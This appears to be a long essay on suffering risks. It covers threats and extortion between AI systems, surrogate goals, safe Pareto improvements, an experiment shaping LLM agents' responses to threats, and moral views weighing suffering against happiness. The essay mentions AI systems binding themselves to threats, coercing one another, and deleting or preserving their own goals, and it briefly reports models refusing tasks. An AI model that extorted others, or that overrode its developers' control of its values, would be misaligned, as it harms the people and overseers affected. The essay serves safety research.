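An outsider can find it hard to tell a threat from a trade. Someone who pays a farmer to stop caging hens is making a trade if the farmer cages them for the eggs. If the farmer bought the cages only because he hoped someone would pay him to get rid of them, he is extorting money. The two farmers may use the same words, but only the first would still cage hens if nobody could pay him to stop. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks that teaching AI systems to detect threats reliably may be critical to preventing the worst outcomes.

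### Giving in or refusing

In a single encounter, the humane agent does better by giving in, because it loses 20 units instead of 50. But giving in leaves the threatener with more resources and makes another threat more likely, whether from the same agent or from others that hear about it. Forethought adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others. These people could therefore lose most of what they have to extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

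Refusing a threat is risky because some threats are not bluffs. Once the humane agent has refused, the paperclip maker gains nothing directly by spending 5 units on suffering, but it may still do so to make its later threats believable, or because it bound itself in advance. Advanced AI systems may be especially good at binding themselves. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could promise to back down if the other had already committed, but it might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

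The humane agent could also adopt a binding policy of never giving in. The paperclip maker risks 5 units to gain 20, so the threat stops being worthwhile once it puts the chance that the humane agent will give in below 20%. The policy would therefore deter the paperclip maker if it knew about the policy beforehand and believed it. The policy would not deter an agent that thought it was a bluff, or one that had committed to the threat before hearing of it. In those cases, the humane agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

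Whether the policy is worth having depends on how common those cases are. Suppose many agents could make the same threat. If the humane agent always pays, all of them will make it, and the humane agent will lose 20 each time. If it always refuses, only those that don't believe or foresee the refusal will make the threat, and it will lose 50 each time if they all follow through. Refusing then loses less on average as long as those agents are fewer than 40% of the total. For someone who cared only about preventing suffering, the only argument for refusing is that payments would encourage or finance later threats, since nobody suffers when the humane agent pays.

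Baumann also argues that a policy of refusal makes threateners worse off, so they may punish agents for adopting it, to discourage others. The punishment would have to be something the humane agent cares about, such as suffering. He doesn't consider this objection decisive, and thinks a firm commitment to refuse might still be valuable. A legal system that prevented threats would remove the dilemma, but Forethought doubts that all the parties would agree to one or that it would last.

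### How much executed threats would matter

Forethought also asks how the value of the future would change if executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of all resources. The answer depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad. Some views are bounded above, meaning that they limit how good the future can be. Once there are enough good lives, further ones add almost nothing. A bounded view can subtract the bad from the good and then apply the limit to the result, or it can total the good and the bad separately, each with its own limit or none, and then subtract.

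Suppose, for illustration, that the future contains 10,000 units of resources, each of which can produce one unit of good or one unit of bad, and that 2% of them are used to carry out threats. Any view that sets a limit sets it at 100.

| Moral view | Value without executed threats | Value with executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, good and bad count equally | 10,000 | 9,600 |
| No limit, bad counts 100 times as much | 10,000 | −10,200 |
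| Limit on the net good, good and bad count equally | 100 | 100 |
| Limit on the net good, bad counts 100 times as much | 100 | −10,200 |
| Separate limits on good and bad | 100 | 0 |
| Limit on the good only, counted separately | 100 | −100 |

On the third view the threats make no difference, because there is far more good than it takes to reach the limit. It is the only one of the six views on which Forethought considers a "mostly-great" future likely, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could have. If good and bad have separate limits, a rich civilisation produces enough of each to reach both, so the future is worth nothing overall. The first view loses only 4% in the table, but the table assumes that all remaining resources go to whatever that view values most. Forethought calls the outcome uncertain on such views, because people with other unlimited goals would want the same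 resources for something else.

These values depend heavily on how much weight bad things get. If bad things counted 10 times as much as good things instead of 100 times, the future would be worth 7,800 on the second view and still worth 100 on the fourth. Even among people who think suffering outweighs happiness, some would see these threats as a modest loss and others as a reason to wish the future had never happened.

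Forethought is very unsure which moral view is right. Since most of the views it considers are sensitive to executed threats, it concludes that people should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires large sacrifices. This conclusion assumes a certain share of resources, and Forethought doesn't estimate how likely that share is. It says it hasn't studied threats in depth and calls the public writing on them "very limited". Learning about the subject can make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to publish their work. That caution is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence for judging how serious the problem is.

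### Surrogate goals

One proposal accepts that threats will happen and tries to make carrying them out harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently thought of a similar idea, a decoy against sign inversion.

A surrogate goal is a goal added to draw threats away from what an agent really cares about, and it is meant to be harmless to frustrate. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere, and if she refuses to pay and he makes it, she is still alive.

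People can't easily choose to care about such a thing, but the builders of an AI system might be able to make it care. Suppose the humane agent hands its 50 units to an AI system that shares its values, but would also give up as much to stop the paperclip maker from spending 5 units on platinum spheres as to stop it from spending 5 units on suffering. The paperclip maker can now threaten to make spheres instead. It has the same chance of getting what it demands, and following through uses the same 5 units.

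The table compares the two threats, assuming the system gives in 60% of the time and the paperclip maker always carries out its threat when refused. The first three columns show the value to the humane agent, which doesn't itself care about spheres.

| Threat | If the system pays | If it refuses | Average | Paperclip maker's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 30 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Spheres | 30 | 50 | 38 | 10 |

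The paperclip maker has no reason to prefer one threat to the other, so it might still choose suffering. DiGiovanni proposes having the system care slightly more about the surrogate. If a threat to spend 4.9 units on spheres works as well as a threat to spend 5 on suffering, the paperclip maker's average gain from threatening spheres rises to 10.04, so it should prefer that threat. The humane agent still loses 20 units whenever the system gives in. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't solve this part of the problem, though they can be combined with other defences.

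Baumann tentatively suggests that people may already have something like surrogate goals. Many react strongly when someone burns a flag or a holy book, although this does no direct damage to the country or the religion.

### What a surrogate goal requires

The threatener has to believe that the surrogate goal is real, because it will threaten whatever it thinks the target cares about. Once the target has adopted this goal, it has good reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. AI systems might be able to prove such a change by letting others run accurate simulations of them, or their builders could include the surrogate goal from the start. If the threatener isn't convinced, it will threaten the original goal, which the target still cares about. The target will then respond as it would have anyway, so the attempt won't have made things worse.

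The target also has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it takes threats against the surrogate less seriously, the threatener will go back to threatening suffering, but if it takes them much more seriously, it will attract more threats and lose more resources. The right balance is hard to find because threateners differ. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case where only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance in reputation. Suppose half of all threateners would lose 4 units by making the spheres and the other half would lose 6, while all of them would lose 5 by creating the suffering. The second half would still threaten suffering. They might switch to threatening spheres if the target were more willing to give in to that threat, but this would also make threats more profitable for the first half.

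The surrogate should be something that almost never comes up otherwise, or the agent will waste effort on it when nobody is threatening anything. It should also be separate from the original goal. If someone who fears death chose preventing murder as a surrogate goal, a single death threat would target both goals. Baumann also recommends a surrogate that can grow, such as a sphere that the agent considers worse the larger it is. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding the original goal to the threat.

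Finally, the surrogate goal has to last. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to modify itself would delete such a decoy. Baumann replies that the system could also care about keeping its new goals, though he doesn't know how best to build this in. DiGiovanni worries about the opposite problem, that developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

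### An experiment with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tests whether language models can respond to threats against a surrogate goal as they would to ordinary threats. The surrogate goal was to prevent the threatener from burning its own money. The researchers prepared 101 scenarios, mostly written by GPT-4 and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about him, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount. The model had to choose whether to give in.

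The researchers compared four methods:

- The simplest was an instruction that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- The second was to fine-tune the model on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- The third split the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat in the second conversation and responded to the rewritten version in the third.
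- The fourth was the same as the third, except that a model fine-tuned for the purpose did the rewriting.

The conversations were separate so that the model would make its decision without the information that the original threat was harmless. That information might have made it less likely to give in.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to the two kinds of threat, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple instruction did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, and it gave usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios with the three-step method.

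A model with this surrogate goal should not start protecting money from fire when nobody is making a threat. To check this, the researchers used another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple instruction changed them by a little over 5% if the model could reason in writing first and by more than 10% if it couldn't. The simple instruction also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often. The three-step method had little or no effect on these scores, and the researchers prefer it overall.

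The experiment shows that a model can treat a harmless threat as if it were harmful, at least when it has only two possible responses and the ordinary version of the threat is obvious. It didn't test whether surrogate goals deflect threats, because the threats were fixed in advance and no threatener chose between them. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the final instructions told them how to handle both kinds of threat. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, so the models were old by the time the paper appeared, and newer ones might follow a simple instruction better.

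### Improvements that need no agreement about who would win

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one changes how the parties bargain and leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Two states could replace a war with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have. Two AI systems could simulate the war and honour the result. Neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair division.

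Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who wins. They could, however, agree to improve every possible outcome at once:

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
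| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change the players' preferences between outcomes and gambles, so they have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. They write down their choices, and binding commitments made beforehand determine what they actually do. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of only 5 in 12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. The improvements in the middle rows are possible because the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never normally concede, since swerving is always better. But if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8.

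Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the players can also make side contracts with outsiders, such improvements exist "essentially whenever the game is not constant sum". The method therefore reaches its limit in constant-sum games, where the players' interests are exactly opposed.

Even when several improvements would each help everyone, bargaining can fail if each side insists on a different one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) address this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, where the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, as they do when each insists on its favourite, there is no meeting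 and both get 0.

The programs in the paper can renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies. If the result is wasteful, each lists better outcomes it would accept, and they switch to one on both lists. If the lists have nothing in common, the programs follow their original strategies. The main theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. The first two slots are efficient, and the lower payoff in each is 1, so both assistants get at least 1 instead of 0.

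A player can safely accept this minimum because it gives the other side no more than complete surrender would, so it doesn't reward harder bargaining. The proof assumes that players choose their programs independently, can read each other's code exactly and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In a later agenda, from 2026, DiGiovanni treats these assumptions as open problems. He also says that the method needs revising because it offers the minimum even to a player that has become more aggressive, which invites exploitation. A related worry is that agents will make larger demands if they expect failed negotiations to do less damage.

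### Why a cruel agent is different

A surrogate goal works only if carrying out the original threat is a waste for the threatener, so Oesterheld and colleagues describe the threatened harm as something the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. Suppose the paperclip maker is slightly cruel and values a unit of suffering half as much as a unit of paperclips. It then loses only 2.5 units' worth of paperclips by putting 5 units into suffering, so it would rather threaten to do that than threaten to put 5 units into spheres. The humane agent can still adapt by having its system take a threat of 2.5 units' worth of spheres as seriously as a threat of 5 units of suffering.

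This adjustment stops working when the agent values suffering as much as paperclips. It then loses nothing by carrying out the original threat, but would lose something by making any sphere. If it values suffering more than anything else, it will use its resources to create suffering whether or not anyone gives it more. An offer to stop would be a trade, like the deal over shrines, and a surrogate goal would not affect it. Handing over the 20 units unconditionally would be a disaster, because the cruel agent would use them to create four times as much suffering as it had threatened to create with 5 units.

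Other safe Pareto improvements also lose much of their value. Replacing a war with a lottery at the same odds helps ordinary rivals, but it can make a humane agent worse off against a cruel one, because the humane agent in the two-agent model benefited from the war's destructiveness. The guarantee for renegotiating programs gives the humane agent no protection against the cruel one, because its worst efficient outcome is a universe full of suffering, which is already the worst outcome in the model. Against a paperclip maker, the humane agent's worst efficient outcome is a universe full of paperclips, which is worth 0 to it, so the guarantee would protect it from anything worse, including executed threats that outweigh all the flourishing.

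## How likely are such futures, and how heavily should they weigh?

Surrogate goals and similar methods do little against an agent that wants suffering for its own sake, so it matters how likely such an agent is to gain power. Nobody can calculate this probability. There are good reasons to think it is small, but even a small chance could matter more than a much larger chance of accidental suffering.

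### A narrow target

Yudkowsky pointed out that few of the goals a powerful agent could have would single out suffering. Human motives seem to make a deliberate hell even less likely. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Most atrocities were a means to something else or a side effect, and even sadists may partly have wanted power or status. He concludes that the best kind of future is much more likely than the worst.

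The premise is weaker than it sounds, because a sadist can want suffering without thinking it is bad, and people who believe in retribution think that some suffering is good. Sotala and Gloor also write that "no one intrinsically wants things to go badly", but then describe one of the Columbine school shooters, who wrote at length about wanting to torture people. Both statements can be true, because he may have thought that a world in which he tortured people would be going well.

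Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept MacAskill's premise but reject his conclusion, because harming people is much easier than helping them. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people today, but hardly anyone could save as many. A body or an ecosystem needs many parts to work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. Mistakes and side effects are therefore more likely to do harm than good, and a terrible future could arise without anyone wanting it.

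This is a better argument for expecting extinction than for expecting vast suffering. The driver's victims die, and a broken ecosystem supports less life. Suffering on an astronomical scale would require someone or something to keep enormous numbers of minds running for a long time. Factory farming shows that a well-functioning economy can produce mass suffering as a by-product, but such cases are evidence for incidental s-risks, not deliberate ones.

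### Many routes

Deliberate suffering could still come from a vengeful ruler, a reversed objective or a threat that is carried out. Sotala and Gloor add that the makers of the first superintelligence might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs to torment others, there would be about 8,000 such places. A system could also learn from human history to give too much weight to values that excuse suffering. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Such a system might permit or even glorify suffering while sharing most of what people care about.

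The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that separate routes add up. If there are ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{10} \approx 1.0\%.$$

The routes don't have to be fully independent for their small chances to add up. Suppose that all ten require digital minds that can feel, that there is an even chance such minds are possible, and that each route still has an overall chance of 0.1%. The total falls only to 0.99%. It would fall to 0.1% if the ten could only happen together.

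A more serious problem is that the 0.1% is a guess. People who list frightening scenarios may overestimate the probability of every one for the same reason, such as how easy they are to imagine. Adding up ten such estimates also adds up their errors, and a longer list makes the total error larger.

### A rare cause with a large effect

An agent that wanted suffering would probably produce far more of it from the same resources than one that caused it by accident. If digital workers happened to suffer, most of the computing power would still go into their work, whereas a cruel agent could design minds that did nothing but suffer. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) uses "dolorium" to mean matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible per unit of energy. He thinks computers built for any other purpose would matter several orders of magnitude less.

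Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of accidental suffering with an intensity of 1 and a 0.01% chance of deliberate suffering with an intensity of 1,000, where intensity means the amount of suffering per unit of resources. If both use the same resources, the expected amounts are

$$0.01 \times 1 = 0.01 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.0001 \times 1000 = 0.1.$$

Deliberate suffering is a hundred times less likely than accidental suffering but accounts for ten times as much of the expected total. Someone who wants to reduce that total should therefore worry more about deliberate suffering, unless accidental suffering is at least ten times easier to prevent.

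Other guesses give the opposite result. If the chance of deliberate suffering were one in a million, it would contribute 0.001. If the cruel agent controlled a twentieth of the resources that the accidental suffering would use, deliberate suffering would contribute 0.005. The figure of 1,000 is as much a guess as the probabilities, because nobody has built a mind for either purpose.

### What the published judgements rest on

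Sotala and Gloor describe s-risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, but they don't give a number. They base this on a survey of ways large-scale suffering could arise and on past examples of technology causing harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The two judgements are compatible if most s-risks are much milder than the worst. A future where one person in a billion is miserable could count as an s-risk, and that is a far less specific outcome than a universe devoted to torment.

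Neither judgement comes from a model or a record of similar events, and the Center for Reducing Suffering says that nobody can calculate a precise probability. The usual ways to estimate a risk don't help here because there are no past cases to count and experts can't test their forecasts against results. Any estimate also depends on whether digital minds can suffer. A number can still make an argument clearer, as in the example above, but a precise probability for a deliberate s-risk shouldn't inspire much confidence.

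### Should tiny probabilities count?

One might object that expected values should not govern our choices when the probabilities are so small and the stakes so large. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back an infinite sum tomorrow. If there is any chance that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is infinite, but it seems foolish to pay. One solution is to treat sufficiently improbable events as impossible.

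The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that s-risks as a whole are not that improbable. It points out that they could come about in many ways, that cruelty, indifference and natural processes have all caused mass suffering before, and that technology and population growth could increase the scale. This argument is convincing for s-risks in general, but less so for the risk of an agent that wants as much suffering as possible, because most of the familiar examples, such as factory farms, result from indifference.

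Any cutoff is also arbitrary, and its effect depends on how we group the scenarios. Suppose we ignore everything with a probability below one in a million. We would then ignore each of a hundred separate scenarios with a probability of one in ten million, though together they have a probability of about one in 100,000, ten times the cutoff. The chance that a project makes a difference can also be much smaller than the risk itself. A project that removed a hundredth of a 0.01% risk would have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Refusing to support any such project would rule out many that, together, might be well worth doing.

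The objection is strongest when the argument for taking a scenario seriously rests entirely on the size of the harm. If someone defends a scenario with a probability of one in 10^20 by saying that it would involve 10^40 victims, they could answer any doubt about the probability by adding more victims. The objection is weaker for a risk of one in 10,000, since people buy insurance against less likely events.

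### Pleasure and pain as an engineering problem

The same resources could be used for happiness, so how heavily an s-risk should weigh depends on how suffering compares with flourishing. That comparison is partly a physical question of how much pleasure or pain a given amount of energy could produce, and partly a moral question of how much pleasure, if any, makes up for a given amount of pain.

Shulman calls the pleasurable counterpart of dolorium "hedonium". If a civilisation makes an amount $h$ of hedonium and $d$ of dolorium, which yield $H$ units of pleasure and $D$ units of pain per unit of energy, its net pleasure is roughly

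$$hH - dD.$$

By default, he expects that $H = D$. In animals, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. He thinks this evolved because an animal that suffers a deadly injury loses all its future offspring, while a single mating adds only a few at most. The designer of an artificial mind could ignore such considerations and set either feeling to its maximum. Even weak benevolence would then make the future good on balance, as long as it led to somewhat more hedonium than dolorium.

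Comparing the parts of the two experiences gives this some support. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, notes that pain makes an animal try to stop what is happening and avoid it in future, while pleasure makes it try to continue and seek it out again. Many of the mental processes involved look like mirror images, though others, such as the hormones, do not. But he also says it is hard to find the point where pleasure begins. A simple learning program might receive rewards between 0 and 1. If we take 0.5 as neutral, it has both good and bad experiences, but if we take 1 as neutral, it has only bad ones, and we can't tell from its behaviour which is right.

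Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a subject can notice. But a machine designed to produce as many such differences as possible might not seem to suffer much. Knutsson also notes that a machine that produces pain might be cheaper to develop than one that produces pleasure, even if both cost the same to run.

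*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the view that pleasure and pain are opposite directions on a single scale, which would make them comparable in principle. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses a rival view, on which people mainly want to get rid of needs and discomforts. On that view, nothing is better than perfect contentment, so even an artificial mind may be unable to feel a pleasure as good as the worst suffering is bad. Engineering alone therefore can't settle the physical question, because the answer depends on what pleasure and pain are.

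### Four exchange rates

Suppose $H$ and $D$ were equal. A future with three galaxies of hedonium and one of dolorium would have a net value of 2 if pleasure and pain counted equally, but −7 if pain counted ten times as much. The table compares four moral views on the civilisation described earlier, in which 10^35 people are happy and 10^25 are miserable. It assumes that each happy life contains as much happiness as each miserable one contains suffering.

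| View | What can make up for suffering | Is this civilisation better than an empty universe? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | An equal amount of happiness | Yes, by far |
| Weighted | $k$ times as much happiness | Yes, if $k$ is below 10 billion |
| Threshold | Enough happiness, unless the suffering is too extreme | No, if even one life is past the threshold |
| Strictly lexical | Nothing | No |

A lexical view gives one consideration absolute priority over others, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. On a strictly lexical view about suffering, happiness matters only when two outcomes contain the same amount of suffering. A threshold view gives this priority only to extreme suffering.

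Tomasik defends a threshold view with a thought experiment. Pressing a button would create two people in bliss and one who is tortured, and nobody could help the tortured person. He thinks it obvious that we shouldn't press it and suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he hasn't surveyed anyone. People can also arrive at a suffering-focused view without a threshold. Sotala and Gloor mention prioritarianism, which holds that helping someone matters more the worse off they are, and the idea that we should make people happy rather than create additional happy people.

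### Mogensen's argument

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that a threshold view follows from premises that many people accept. One premise is that some number of lives of pure agony, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives barely not worth living. The other is that enough of these barely bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

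The first step shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. If it were no worse than, say, a million of them, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion million barely bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. Now take any number of blissful lives. By the second premise, enough barely bad lives would outweigh them. A single tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives together, so it must outweigh the blissful lives too. In symbols, with $\succ$ for "is better than",

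$$X \succ X + Y + n[L] \succ X + Y + [T],$$

where $X$ is the existing population, $Y$ the blissful lives, $n[L]$ the barely bad ones and $[T]$ the tortured one.

Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion, but avoiding it has problems of its own. If we say that some populations can't be compared, we block the first step, but some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, still outweighs any amount of bliss. Ten billion is very few if the future contains 10^28 people, an estimate he cites.

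Rejecting the first premise means accepting that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Rejecting the second means accepting that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones can outweigh them. Animals such as chickens and fish exist in enormous numbers and may have barely bad lives, so this view may also be attractive because it would stop their lives from outweighing the best human ones. Either reply allows happiness to make up for torture but leaves open how much happiness it takes.

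Mogensen also doubts a popular intuition in favour of threshold views. In a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, the happiness of a whole city, Omelas, depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens walk away. Readers who sympathise with them may think that no happiness could outweigh such misery, or they may object to using the child. If the child lived in a distant country, and the city's happiness didn't depend on her misery but would be lost in the effort to save her, Mogensen would no longer feel that the city had to save her.

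### Objections to suffering-focused views

The best-known objection is that these views seem to favour extinction. If nothing can make up for suffering, it would be best if all sentient life ended at once, and many philosophers think this is enough to refute the view. Threshold views have a similar problem, because someone in the future will almost certainly suffer terribly. Mogensen offers two replies on their behalf. The first is that the threshold could be so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. The second is that a ranking of outcomes isn't a complete theory of what to do, so we might have other strong reasons to preserve humanity. The first reply helps little here, because a cruel agent would try to push its victims past any threshold.

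Toby Ord objects that a threshold creates a strange jump, where suffering just past it is infinitely worse than suffering just short of it. Tomasik suggests placing the threshold where the person suffering would no longer agree to continue for any future reward. This explains the jump, but he admits that pleasure could be treated the same way. Someone experiencing extreme pleasure might accept any amount of later suffering to make it last, and it isn't clear why the tortured person's judgement should count but not this person's. Tomasik thinks no neutral standpoint exists and chooses to side with the person being tortured.

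Lexical views also have trouble with risk. Almost everything we do has some tiny chance of leading to extreme suffering. If any such chance outweighs all ordinary benefits, we can do hardly anything except reduce it. We could ignore chances that are small enough, but then we might accept a thousand risks one at a time that we would reject together. Weighted views avoid this problem, but they require a value for $k$, which the physical facts don't determine.

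### What to work on

These disagreements have practical consequences. Suppose a civilisation that survives has a 99% chance of creating 100 units of flourishing and a 1% chance of creating 100 units of suffering. Survival then has an expected value of $99 - k$, compared with 0 for extinction. The table compares lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point with moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one.

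| Weight on suffering ($k$) | Value of reducing extinction risk | Value of reducing the s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 10.1 |

The s-risk becomes a better target than extinction once $k$ exceeds about 8. At $k = 100$, preventing extinction is slightly harmful, and on a lexical view it would be harmful however unlikely the bad future was. The facts can matter as much as the moral weight. If an agent designed the bad future to contain 1,000 times as much suffering, even someone with a symmetric view would prefer extinction, unless that future had a chance of less than about one in 1,000 or the good future was designed just as efficiently for happiness.

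Someone who gives suffering great weight doesn't have to oppose efforts to prevent extinction. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce either extinction risk or s-risk without increasing the other, so that people with different values can work together. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that s-risks are very neglected, and that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than creating a utopia. A little extra work could therefore achieve more than the probabilities alone suggest.

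Improving people's values, or the institutions that will shape the future, could both increase flourishing and reduce suffering. Nick Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, object that this rule treats almost every future as either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. They argue that people can also affect the long term by influencing which values and institutions become permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, warn that if suffering should weigh very heavily, even a free and wealthy society could lose much of its value by tolerating some suffering.

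Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of several factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that these factors range from zero to one, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely. But leaving them out can change which work looks best, because making a civilisation more capable increases the value of a good future but could also make a bad one worse.

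Broad efforts, such as promoting norms against risking large-scale suffering, can help in many possible futures. But they also affect many things at once, so the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks narrower work, such as research on making AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, may be less likely to backfire.

AI is important to all these priorities because, as Sotala and Gloor argue, a superintelligence could prevent s-risks as well as cause them. If it became the world's highest authority, it could stop anyone else from creating suffering, including suffering that results from competition and that nobody wants but nobody can stop alone. The same power would let a system with bad goals create suffering unopposed. Work on giving AI systems human values should therefore reduce many s-risks, but the Center on Long-Term Risk considers it neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding them.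 A system that faithfully obeyed a sadist would not prevent suffering, and a system with the wrong goals might still cause little of it.

Sotala and Gloor also suggest giving a system a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check. Reducing suffering, though seemingly an obvious choice, could be a dangerous goal if there were several powerful systems, because the others could coerce this one by threatening to create suffering.
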